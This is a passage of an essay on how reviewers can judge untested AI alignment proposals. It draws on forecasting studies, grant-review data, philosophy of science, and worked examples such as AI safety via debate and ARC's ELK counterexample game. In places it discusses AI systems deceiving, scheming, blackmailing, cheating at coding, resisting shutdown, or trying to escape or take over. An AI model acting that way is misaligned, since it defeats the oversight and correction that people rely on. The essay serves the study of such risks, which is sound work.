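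### What the first reviewers overlooked

Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' written comments to see what had changed. The first reviewers often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. One admitted that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". The first group said little about the design of the experiments, and almost nothing about missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements or whether a method would work more widely.

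The later reviewers criticised one AI idea for measuring success differently from earlier work and another for being very expensive to run. They also pointed out that a third, an elaborate scheme for making a model more empathetic, did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

A careful reader could have caught some of these faults from the proposals. One AI idea relied on a dataset that does not exist, and anyone can check whether a plan includes a comparison with the best existing method. But careful reading would not have shown how the empathy scheme would perform. Reviewers with more time or a better checklist would probably have done better, but only on the faults that were visible in advance.

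Six of the AI ideas called for people to rate the model's output, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A large part of one idea's appeal had been its plan to consult native speakers of several languages. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the results.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and current models may well produce better ideas. The finding about reviewers is more likely to still hold, since a newer model can presumably also make a weak idea sound convincing.

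### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts the simpler question of which of two published methods did better on a given set of benchmarks. For example, the two methods might be ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safety training. The 45 pairs covered five topics, including alignment. Five researchers with a relevant background judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it.

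The panel's majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, slightly worse than chance. Using only the most accurate expert on each topic raised this to 60%, but Wen and colleagues chose those experts by their accuracy on the same pairs.

The experts did not agree much with each other either. Individuals sided with their panel's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues likened to the agreement between NeurIPS committees. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would side with their majority 69% of the time.

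Mathematical complexity was one thing that misled the experts. Wen and colleagues picked out pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea had performed worse, and found that the experts often chose it. The mistake is understandable, because equations show that the author is competent and has worked hard, and a reader who cannot test the method may take them as a sign that it works.

The test exaggerates the harm, however. Because the complex idea always loses in the test, any preference for complexity looks like an error, even though the same preference would help on pairs where the complex idea won. The result shows that experts use mathematics as a cue, but not how much this lowers their accuracy overall. A similar warning applies to reviewers of alignment theory, because a hard theorem can make them too confident in its assumptions.

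Wen and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature. It judged 29 of the 45 pairs correctly (64.4%), and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. It was slightly biased toward more mathematical ideas too, scoring about 80% when the more mathematical idea won and 74% when it lost. Models without this training did no better than guessing. On the 45 pairs, the trained model got only two more right than the best experts, too few to show that it was better.

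The trained model then predicted the winner in 33 comparisons between an unpublished idea from the execution study and an existing method. It got 63.6% right. If most of the new ideas failed to beat the existing methods, always picking the existing method would also have scored well, and the result would be weaker evidence that the model can judge new ideas.

### What current AI systems can forecast

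By October 2026, general-purpose models could predict experimental results better than chance without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) showed five models the code for a machine learning task, its current score and a proposed change, and asked for the new score. The researchers had results for 269 such changes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

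All five models underestimated large effects, which matters if the aim is to find rare big successes. Accuracy also varied a lot between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation on a task about detecting toxic comments and 39% on one about identifying dog breeds. Bansal and colleagues had also asked for half of the changes to be designed to make the score worse, so the direction of the effect may have been easier to guess than for ideas that are all meant to succeed.

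Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models a series of past experiments and asked them to predict the score of the next one. The simplest rule, predicting that the next score will equal the last, had an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors, and would close 90% of it by October 2030 if the trend continued. Jaffe and Sherburn did not compare the models' forecasts with people's.

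Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with people at designing experiments. They recruited 24 experts to work on eight research problems, with an AI system writing and running the code. Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert on each problem to reach the same result. But the model could run an experiment, look at the score and try again, which a referee reading a theory cannot do. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although a drop of that size on four problems could be due to chance.

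Past results appear to help forecasters more than extra thought does. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assembled records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Claude Opus 5 ranked experiments it had not seen by how much it expected each to improve the result. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the true order when it had no records, and 0.77 when it had records of other experiments in the same setting.

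In one of these settings, Wang and colleagues tried 13 models. The weakest model with records (0.64) did slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Having Opus 5 reason longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records raised the correlation to 0.89 even when it reasoned very little.

Records from other settings helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, and applying them mechanically can produce wrong forecasts. For example, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon, a training algorithm, would improve a model, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But the model's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. The language model had predicted the loss almost exactly without seeing any records.

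Reading more papers may not substitute for such records. In *rTaste* (2026), six AI systems proposed small experiments based on recent papers and forecast whether each would succeed. Even after reading and searching on their own, their forecasts were not measurably better than those of a model that had seen only the original paper and the experimental plans. The study ran each condition only once and had no human forecasters, so it does not show whether wider reading would help a human specialist.

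### Knowing when a forecast is possible

Experts may be better at recognising which outcomes they can predict than at predicting them. *SciPredict* (2026) tested forecasts of experiments in the natural sciences. Human experts were right about 20% of the time and AI models 14% to 26%. But the experts were right about 80% of the time when they thought the outcome could be predicted without doing the experiment, and about 5% of the time when they thought it couldn't. An editor could therefore ask referees how predictable a result is to learn which of their forecasts to trust.

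AI safety researchers show something similar, at least in how often they agree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals for safety experiments. Four researchers read each group of three proposals. They scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

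Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, which Baig and colleagues report was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher was strongly confident after discussion, they agreed with the other pair in 68% of 65 comparisons. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different views about whether a technique would work.

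Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences with a large gap between the scores, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and most other models were close to chance.

These proposals are the most relevant in any of the studies, but nobody carried them out, so the 77% figure measures agreement about unusually clear cases. The researchers might share a mistaken view of what works.

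### Whether grant scores predict results

Grant reviewers judge projects that are larger than prompting experiments and sometimes take years. An analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants found that reviewers' scores predicted later output. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents. Scores still predicted citations and publications among applicants with similar publication records, experience and institutions, so they reflected more than an applicant's reputation.

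Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds anything lower. Within this group, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in output. In a random pair of grants, one with citations above the median and one below, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

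The two analyses are compatible. The average grant in the full data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A difference of 15%, or about 44 citations, is real but small compared with the variation between grants. Fang and colleagues also included few of the weaker applications, which reviewers find easier to tell apart from good ones. The top 2% received significantly more citations than the rest, but between the 2% and 20% marks the scores were almost useless for predicting citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could identify the best fifth of applications and choose among them by lottery.

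Both analyses cover only funded projects, because rejected projects usually have no results to count. They also rely on citations, which have become more common over time. However, *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a survey of the evidence that similarly described grant review as, at best, a weak predictor of later performance.

### How far this applies to theories about future systems

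None of these studies tested how well anyone can judge a theory about AI systems that do not exist. The prompting projects took about 100 hours each, the forecasts by AI models were about experiments with a numerical score, and even the grants produced papers that could be counted within a few years.

Forecasting is probably harder for theories about superintelligent systems. The models that Wang and colleagues tested improved mainly when they could see the results of similar experiments, and people presumably learn to forecast in a similar way. Nobody has past results showing which of these theories were right. Specialists know of many failed alignment proposals, but most failed on paper, because somebody found a counterexample.

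In other ways, alignment reviewers may have an easier task. Wen and colleagues asked experts to choose between two methods that had both reached a published comparison, where a small difference in scores could decide the winner. These results are no reason to ignore a specific flaw that a reviewer finds, because finding a flaw is not forecasting. The NIH results also suggest that reviewers are better at rejecting weak work than at ranking good work.

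Venues could begin to collect the missing evidence on proposals that researchers can test on current models. Before anyone runs the experiment, an editor could ask each referee for the probability of a stated result. Registered reports would suit this because journals assess them before the results exist. After a few dozen such papers, the editor would begin to see which referees' forecasts were reliable.

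### When few proposals are promising

Even fairly good reviewers will pass mostly bad proposals if good ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of untested proposals are promising, and that reviewers pass 60% of the promising ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 proposals, 50 are promising, and 30 of those pass. Of the other 950, 190 pass. Only 30 of the 220 proposals that pass, or 14%, are promising.

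That is still nearly three times the initial 5%. By the earlier thresholds, it is high enough to justify reading a proposal but not relying on it. The 780 rejected proposals include 20 promising ones.

These hypothetical reviewers are better than most of the real ones above. Given one promising proposal and one unpromising one, they would favour the promising one 70% of the time, if they chose at random whenever both received the same verdict. Wen's expert panels were right 48.9% of the time on a comparable task, and Fang and colleagues found a figure of 54% for grants. If alignment reviewers could do no better than 54%, they might pass 28% of promising proposals and 20% of the rest, and only 7% of the proposals they passed would be promising.

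If the aim is a list of proposals that people can trust, rejecting more of the unpromising ones helps more than approving more of the promising ones. If reviewers approved 90% of promising proposals instead of 60%, the share of approved proposals that are promising would rise from 14% to only 19%. If they still approved 60% of promising proposals but approved 10% of the others instead of 20%, that share would rise to 24%.

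An editor could also add a second reviewer. If the two reviewers made independent mistakes and both had to approve a proposal, 56 of the 1,000 would pass, and 18 of those, or 32%, would be promising. But the editor would reject the other 32 of the 50 promising proposals. A forum that only wanted to decide what to read could instead accept any proposal that either reviewer liked. That would keep 42 of the 50, but its members would have 384 proposals to read.

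## When a proposal is untested and when it is unfalsifiable

Reviewers could shorten their lists by discarding unfalsifiable claims, meaning those that no observation, counterexample or proof could count against. But discarding untested proposals as well would be a serious mistake, because a claim that nobody has tested may still be falsifiable. Philosophers discuss this difference as part of the demarcation problem, which is how to distinguish science from non-science.

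### Claims that rule something out

Karl Popper started thinking about the problem in Vienna in 1919. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) recalled describing a child to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately attributed the case to feelings of inferiority, though he had not seen the child. Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save it. On Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. A theory that fits both men equally well gives no reason to expect one act over the other.

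Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Finding no shift would have counted against the theory. Popper concluded that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and that a test supports a theory only if the theory could have failed it.

A theory can meet this standard before anyone has tested it. Einstein's theory met it before the eclipse of 1919, and Popper thought it would have done so even if the instruments of the time were too poor to give a sure answer. He also thought an unfalsifiable theory could have value. He expected that much of what Freud and Adler had noticed might one day become part of a testable psychology.

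### Where to put the blame for a failed prediction

Popper's standard is hard to apply because scientists never test a hypothesis on its own. The physicist Pierre Duhem gave an example from optics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Franz Neumann held that polarised light vibrates parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener calculated that, if so, a particular experiment should produce light and dark bands, but it did not. Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that the brightness of light depends on the average kinetic energy of its vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's hypothesis could be kept by giving up this assumption.

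The experiment therefore showed that at least one assumption was wrong, but not which one. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the body apart, rather than to a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately.

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, took the idea much further, arguing that people can hold on to any statement by changing enough of their other beliefs, even if they have to plead hallucination or revise the laws of logic. Philosophers often combine the two arguments as the Duhem-Quine thesis, but Duhem's narrower one is more useful to a reviewer. Suppose researchers test a method for making a model accept shutdown, and the model resists. The method's author may answer, perhaps correctly, that the researchers trained the model too briefly or that it was too weak to understand what they wanted.

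That does not make the blame arbitrary. Duhem noted that a physicist is justified in blaming one hypothesis only to the extent that he is confident in all the others. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, the test set-up independently has a 90% chance of being sound, and the test fails if either is wrong. A failure then raises the probability that the idea is wrong from 50% to 91%. If the set-up has only a 50% chance of being sound, the probability rises to 67%. An author can make a proposal easier to refute by saying beforehand what would count as a fair test.

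### Programmes that predict and programmes that patch

Imre Lakatos thought Popper's standard would condemn some of the best science. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should seem to shift over the year as the Earth moves. Astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published, but they had accepted his theory long before then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains.

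Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, therefore judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of central claims, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. When a planet strayed from its expected path, Newton's followers could propose an unknown planet and calculate where to look for it. This adjustment protected Newton's theory, but it also gave astronomers a new prediction to test, which in the case of Uranus led them to Neptune. Marxists, by contrast, explained why the first socialist revolution had happened in backward Russia only after it had happened. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its changes led to surprising predictions, some of which came true, and degenerating if its supporters changed it only to explain facts already known.

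He also wanted critics to be lenient with new programmes, which may take decades to produce results. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which appeared after both men had died.

Much alignment theory is mathematical and predicts no observations, so this test does not apply to it directly. But Lakatos seems to have first developed the idea of degeneration for a programme of that kind, Rudolf Carnap's attempt to measure how strongly evidence supports a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos complained that Carnap kept solving problems created by his own earlier solutions. Carnap had set out to explain how facts support scientific theories and ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. A reviewer of agent foundations can likewise ask whether a new theorem helps with the original question about AI or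 only removes a difficulty that an earlier definition introduced.

Such verdicts can be badly wrong. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged that the programme explaining differences in IQ between groups by their environments was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn reported large differences in IQ between generations that heredity could not explain.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that if funders abandon degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, but if they keep funding them as before, the label makes no difference. Lakatos answered that he was appraising programmes, not advising anyone what to do about them. A funder has to decide what to do, but it can use the appraisal to set what a programme should deliver before the next grant.

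### Whether any criterion works

Laudan (1983), in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, argued that philosophers should stop looking for a criterion that separates science from non-science. Popper's criterion, falsifiability, is too broad because it counts astrologers and flat-Earthers as scientists as long as they name some observation that would change their minds. It also handles claims of existence badly, because failing to find atoms, for example, would not conclusively refute the claim that they exist.

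An author can make a research agenda much harder to refute, perhaps without noticing, by moving from "this design is safe" to "some design of this general kind is safe." One unsafe system built to the design would refute the first claim, but no number of failures would refute the second, which is an existence claim.

Laudan found that other criteria did no better. If science were defined as the set of well-tested claims, it would include much of carpentry and exclude a good deal of cosmology. He asked whether a scientist who discusses an untested conjecture, without yet knowing what a good test would be, has stopped doing science, and he plainly thought not. He wanted people to drop the word "pseudoscience" and ask instead how well evidence and argument support a claim.

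Philosophers took up the question again in a 2013 collection edited by Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* credits with reviving the field. In his chapter, *The Demarcation Problem*, Pigliucci objected that Laudan had demanded a strict definition that few useful concepts have. Nobody can state conditions that all games and only games meet, yet people use the word without trouble. Pigliucci proposed comparing fields by how much evidence they have and how coherent their theories are, and accepted that the boundaries would be blurred.

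Two other chapters are more directly useful to reviewers. Boudry distinguished two boundaries, one between science and respectable neighbours such as philosophy, and the other between sound inquiry and its imitations. He argued that only the second matters much. A theorem about idealised reasoners may belong to mathematics instead of empirical science, but this is no objection to it. Sven Ove Hansson defined pseudoscience partly by its supporters presenting claims that are too unreliable to trust as the most reliable knowledge on their subject. By that definition, a researcher does nothing wrong by publishing a speculative alignment scheme and calling it speculative, but a company would be at fault for citing the same scheme as an established safeguard.

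### The precedent of string theory

Physicists have had a similar dispute about string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. The theory is mathematically sophisticated, but no accelerator comes near the energies at which physicists could expect to see the strings. Pigliucci classes it as a proto-science, far from astrology, because it is theoretically strong even though it has not been tested against new evidence.

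In 2014 the physicists George Ellis and Joe Silk published a defence of testability in *Nature*. They were alarmed that some colleagues wanted to accept theories for their elegance and explanatory power, without experimental support. They thought supporters of any theory should be able to say what evidence would persuade them to give it up, and feared that a weaker standard would damage public trust in science. They had some reason to worry about how physicists respond to failed searches. When the Large Hadron Collider did not find the extra particles many string theorists had hoped for, theorists could suppose the particles were too heavy for it to produce.

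The philosopher Richard Dawid had defended the theory's supporters a year earlier, in *String Theory and the Scientific Method*. He argued that some facts about a theory's history can raise its probability before any direct test. He noted that physicists had looked hard for an alternative to string theory without finding a good one, and that earlier theories with similar backing, such as the one that predicted the Higgs boson, had turned out to be right. String theory had also explained things that nobody designed it to explain. Dawid did not think such arguments could replace experiments.

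Dawid's arguments give less support to alignment proposals. Far fewer people have looked for alignment methods than for a theory of quantum gravity, so failing to find an alternative to a proposal is weaker evidence for it. Alignment theorists also have no equivalent of the Higgs boson, because nobody has yet confirmed an earlier theory about controlling superintelligent systems.

Untested proposals can sometimes explain things they were not designed to explain. Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar gave a sensible rule that a known fact supports a research programme if the programme's central ideas were not devised to explain it. By this rule, general relativity gained support from an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Logical induction gains less support from combining logical consistency with learning from patterns, because MIRI was already trying to reconcile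 the two. Any other properties that follow from the same definition would be better evidence that the definition is good.

Even where Dawid is right, his arguments mostly help researchers decide what to work on, which takes much less confidence than relying on a safeguard.

### A design as a conditional claim

String theory makes claims about the world that are either true or false, whereas an alignment proposal is often a design, which by itself is neither, like a drawing of a bridge. Duhem drew a related distinction between experiments that use an accepted theory and experiments that test one. Someone who measures a battery's voltage in order to light a bulb is using the theory of electricity, not testing it.

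Most engineers can rely on such theories or on experience. Laudan recounts Aristotle's view that a shipbuilder needs to know that sealed wood floats, but not why. The builder of the first AI system more capable than people will have no earlier system of that kind to copy, and so needs a much better account of why the design should work.

An author can turn a design into a testable claim by stating that a system built that way will have a particular property under particular assumptions. In the off-switch game, the design is a robot that tries to maximise the value of its actions to a person. The main assumptions are that the robot starts with the correct probabilities and that the person decides rationally. The property is that the robot never expects to do worse by letting the person decide whether to switch it off.

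Researchers can refute a claim like this in several ways. They may prove that no system can meet all its conditions. Elliott Thornley's theorem about shutdown, for example, rules out many designs that would combine some innocent-looking principles of choice with indifference to the shutdown button. They may describe a single case that meets the assumptions but lacks the property. Ryan Carey's example of an overconfident robot refutes the off-switch claim if the claim omits the assumption about correct probabilities. Or they may build the system and find that it resists being switched off.

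If the claim is a proven theorem, it remains true after a failed trial, so the system must have violated one of the theorem's assumptions or departed from the design. The trial is still valuable, because engineers need to know whether real systems meet the assumptions.

Stating claims as conditionals also exposes those that are true but useless. "If an AI system always wants what its designers want, it will accept their corrections when they want it to" cannot be false, but it doesn't help anyone build such a system. A guarantee that depends on many assumptions has a milder version of the same problem. If it needs five independent assumptions and each has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is only 59%.

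### From testable now to protected from any test

Once an author has stated the conditional, a reviewer can ask what could count against it today. The table gives invented examples.

| | Claim | What could count against it today |
|---|---|---|
| Testable now | People answer hard questions better with an assistant trained by iterated amplification | A trial with current models |
| Testable on stand-ins | A training method removes hidden deception | A model that researchers trained to deceive and that still deceives afterwards |
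| Testable only on future systems | A safeguard will hold in a system that outperforms people at everything | A proof, a counterexample or a false assumption |
| Protected from any test | A method works if developers apply it properly, and any failure shows that they did not | Nothing |

Classifying individual claims as untested or unfalsifiable works better than classifying whole papers. The off-switch paper, for example, combines a theorem that anyone can check today with an assumption about the robot's beliefs that nobody can yet test in a superintelligent system.

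Claims can also become easier to test. Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. François Arago described a way to compare the speeds, but nobody could carry it out until Léon Foucault modified it and found that light travels more slowly in water. Until then, the claim was untested but falsifiable. An author who proposes a safeguard for future systems can likewise describe a test to run once it becomes possible.

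Better equipment cannot make a claim testable if its supporters have an answer ready for every result. One warning sign is that they change the meaning of a term whenever someone objects. Lakatos's work on mathematics shows how to tell this from honest repair. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Mathematicians once conjectured that the same sum gives 2 for every polyhedron (a solid with flat faces). But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. A defender can restrict the conjecture to solids without holes, and the new claim covers less but could still be false. If the defender instead defines a polyhedron as a solid for which the sum is 2, the conjecture becomes true by definition, so it cannot be refuted and provides no information about solids.

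Suppose a researcher claims that a training method makes models honest, and a critic uses it to train a model that misleads its users. The researcher can narrow the claim to honest answers to direct questions, which the critic can then test. But if the researcher replies that a model that misleads people cannot have absorbed the training, the claim becomes unfalsifiable, because no model could count as evidence against it.

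Another sign is that opposite results both count as support, as they did for Adler. If someone takes bad behaviour as proof that a system is scheming and good behaviour as proof that it is hiding its scheme, they can't use its behaviour to test whether it is scheming. Their suspicion may still be right, but to make it testable, they need to name a situation in which a schemer would act differently from an honest system, or say what researchers should find inside the model.

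Popper also distrusted theories whose supporters explained away criticism. Marxists could attribute disbelief to class interest, and Freudians could attribute it to repression. MIRI did something similar, though milder, when it predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed without much more discussion.

None of these signs is conclusive, since a critic may really have misunderstood the proposal or a definition may need repair. A reviewer can usually find out whether a proposal is unfalsifiable or only untested by asking the author which result would make them withdraw the claim. The Alignment Journal similarly demands that conceptual arguments be "precise enough to be wrong".

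### The charge against alignment theory

Critics have often called alignment theory unfalsifiable. The best-known recent version of this criticism comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI. Their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange preferences, and that a superintelligent system built with these methods would kill everyone in pursuing those preferences.

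Barnett and colleagues asked for a theory that makes predictions about the AI systems that come before superintelligence, not for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists. They said that without such predictions, Yudkowsky and Soares's theory was "functionally unfalsifiable". They complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had not foreseen today's language models, or how easily developers could make them behave in a friendly way, and had then maintained that their views were compatible with these developments all along. They also objected that the book relies on parables and an analogy with evolution, and called its method closer to theology than to science.

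The complaint about reinterpretation is serious, and Popper made the same one about Marxism. But the essay also treats the theory as testable. Barnett and colleagues wrote that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely or never happens. If the theory does predict this, it is falsifiable and the evidence counts against it. Laudan noticed the same confusion in older disputes, where critics called a view untestable when it had failed its tests.

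Some of the evidence does not favour either side. Yudkowsky and Soares cited AI systems blackmailing people, cheating at coding and flattering users as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answered that people do all these things too, so the cases fit human drives better. Both sides were interpreting behaviour they already knew about. To learn more from such cases, each side would have to say in advance which kinds of misbehaviour its theory makes unlikely.

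In an annotated reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. concedes that Yudkowsky's fondness for metaphors makes the arguments look weaker, but denies that it makes them less relevant to reality. S.K. also suggests why nobody has caught current systems plotting: they may not bother to try unless they know that they could escape or take over. This explanation protects the theory from contrary evidence, but it also predicts that attempts should become more common as systems come to see that they could succeed. That makes it legitimate by Lakatos's standard, provided that its supporters accept the result.

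A commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objected to the demand that only empirical evidence should count. That would be a good objection if the proposal were a theorem, which needs no experiment. It is less convincing for an analogy between evolution and machine learning, because only facts about the two processes can show whether they are alike in the relevant way.

In another discussion, a commenter compared the dispute to an argument about a dog near a growing fire. Early events can test the forecast that the fire will grow and kill the dog against the forecast that it will go out, but not against the forecast that it will grow and the dog will survive. Similarly, people who feared AI made predictions that distinguished them from those who expected no powerful AI in their lifetimes, but few that distinguished them from optimists who also expected it. The commenter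 added that the optimists' forecast is equally hard to refute in the meantime. The book's title expresses great confidence, which a different participant thought should arouse suspicion only when the claim is also hard to test in practice.

Taken literally, the title is falsifiable. If somebody built a superintelligent system with current methods and people survived, they would know the title was false. But a trial that refuted a proposed safeguard might be the catastrophe its designers feared.

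The charge concerns an argument that AI is dangerous, not a proposal for making it safe. A reviewer who thinks the danger is exaggerated has reason to consider a safeguard less valuable, but not less likely to work.

In their own remedy, Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep AI safe by releasing successive versions, watching for problems and fixing them, as they say happened between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Stated as a conditional, their claim is that this process will keep AI systems safe if the systems' abilities grow gradually and serious problems appear while people can still correct them. Developers can test this on each new model, but for systems that could overpower everyone, it is as untested as the proposals of the people Barnett and colleagues criticise.

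## Review standards applied to real proposals

Once an author has said what a system should do and under which assumptions, a reviewer can check a good deal without a full experiment. The reviewer can ask for a proof, search for counterexamples, try the idea in a toy model, have the author write down predictions in advance, or list everything that must be true for the proposal to work. "AI safety via debate" is a good test of these five standards. It appeared in 2018 with very little testing, researchers found a serious flaw about two years later, and others have been repairing and testing it since.

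### Theorems with stated assumptions

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The person might then be able to judge answers that nobody could check without help.

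Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem. They proved that with perfect play, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP. Suppose, for example, that an agent called Alice says there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the judge has time to test only one number. Alice states how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test.

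The theorem is correct, and its proof is two sentences long. But Bob can point to the false half only if he knows how many primes each half contains. Irving and colleagues explicitly assumed that both agents had unlimited computing power.

Referees can check a theorem's deduction separately from its assumptions. Proof-checking software such as Lean can verify every step, and it would have caught the gaps that an outside reviewer found in MIRI's online-learning proof. AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of several famous conjectures in 2026, so checking deductions is becoming easy. People still have to judge the definitions, because the software would accept a valid proof about "honest" agents even if the definition of honesty was useless.

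### Searches for counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, uses the search for counterexamples as a method. It developed the method for what it calls *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. In ARC's example, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief plans to fool the camera, the system may know that the diamond will be gone even though the video will look normal. Researchers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the diamond.

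People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. An honest reporter would translate what the system knows into human terms, while a bad one would work out what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in training and differ only when a theft fools the viewer.

ARC searches for a solution by playing a game between a builder and a breaker:

1. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter.
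2. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail.
3. The builder describes the honest reporter that training should produce in that situation.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's story is implausible or contradicts itself.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another situation. Otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows that it is wrong. The situation doesn't have to be likely. ARC set this strict standard because it fears that a method could work on human-level systems but fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another.

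In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder by submitting proposals. According to its *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning entry had to be one that ARC could not defeat with any counterexample published so far. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 it had offered for the best kind of entry.

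One group of entrants imagined a series of thefts in which the thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, a little faster each time. Eventually the picture goes up between two frames and the viewer sees no sign of the theft. An honest reporter would keep answering that the diamond is gone, while one that imitates the viewer would suddenly switch to saying that it is safe. So the entrants suggested penalising reporters whose answers change a lot when the system's internal state changes only a little. ARC's counterexample was a system that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning, so an honest reporter would have to change its answer suddenly too.

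Without running an experiment, ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families and described how each family could fail. Nobody has tested how many of these methods would have worked on the systems people actually build. One commenter thought that insisting on a method that works for every possible model "locks out the most promising directions".

A breaker can also misread a proposal, and a counterexample is decisive only when both sides agree on what the proposal is. One contestant argued that ARC's counterexample did not apply to their entry. The ARC researcher who replied admitted to misremembering the proposal and perhaps misunderstanding it, and asked for pseudocode or another precise description.

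### Toy models

Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. Two agents saw the whole picture, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing a total of six pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. With four pixels, its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

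A toy model can show that an idea fails even in easy conditions, or that a detail matters more than it seemed to. Here, the liar had to name a digit at the start. When the liar could switch digits during a six-pixel debate, accuracy was only 74.4%.

The experiment could not test the assumption of unlimited computing power because it nearly made that assumption true. The agents explored 10,000 possible continuations before each move of a game that lasted at most six moves. A reviewer should ask which of a proposal's assumptions hold in the toy model only because the researchers built it that way.

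### Predictions written down in advance

The best evidence for writing predictions down comes from registered reports, which journals accept or reject before anyone knows the results. Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think a plausible reason is that registered reports are less affected by selective publication and false positives. Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, so the gap does not show how many of the ordinary results were wrong.

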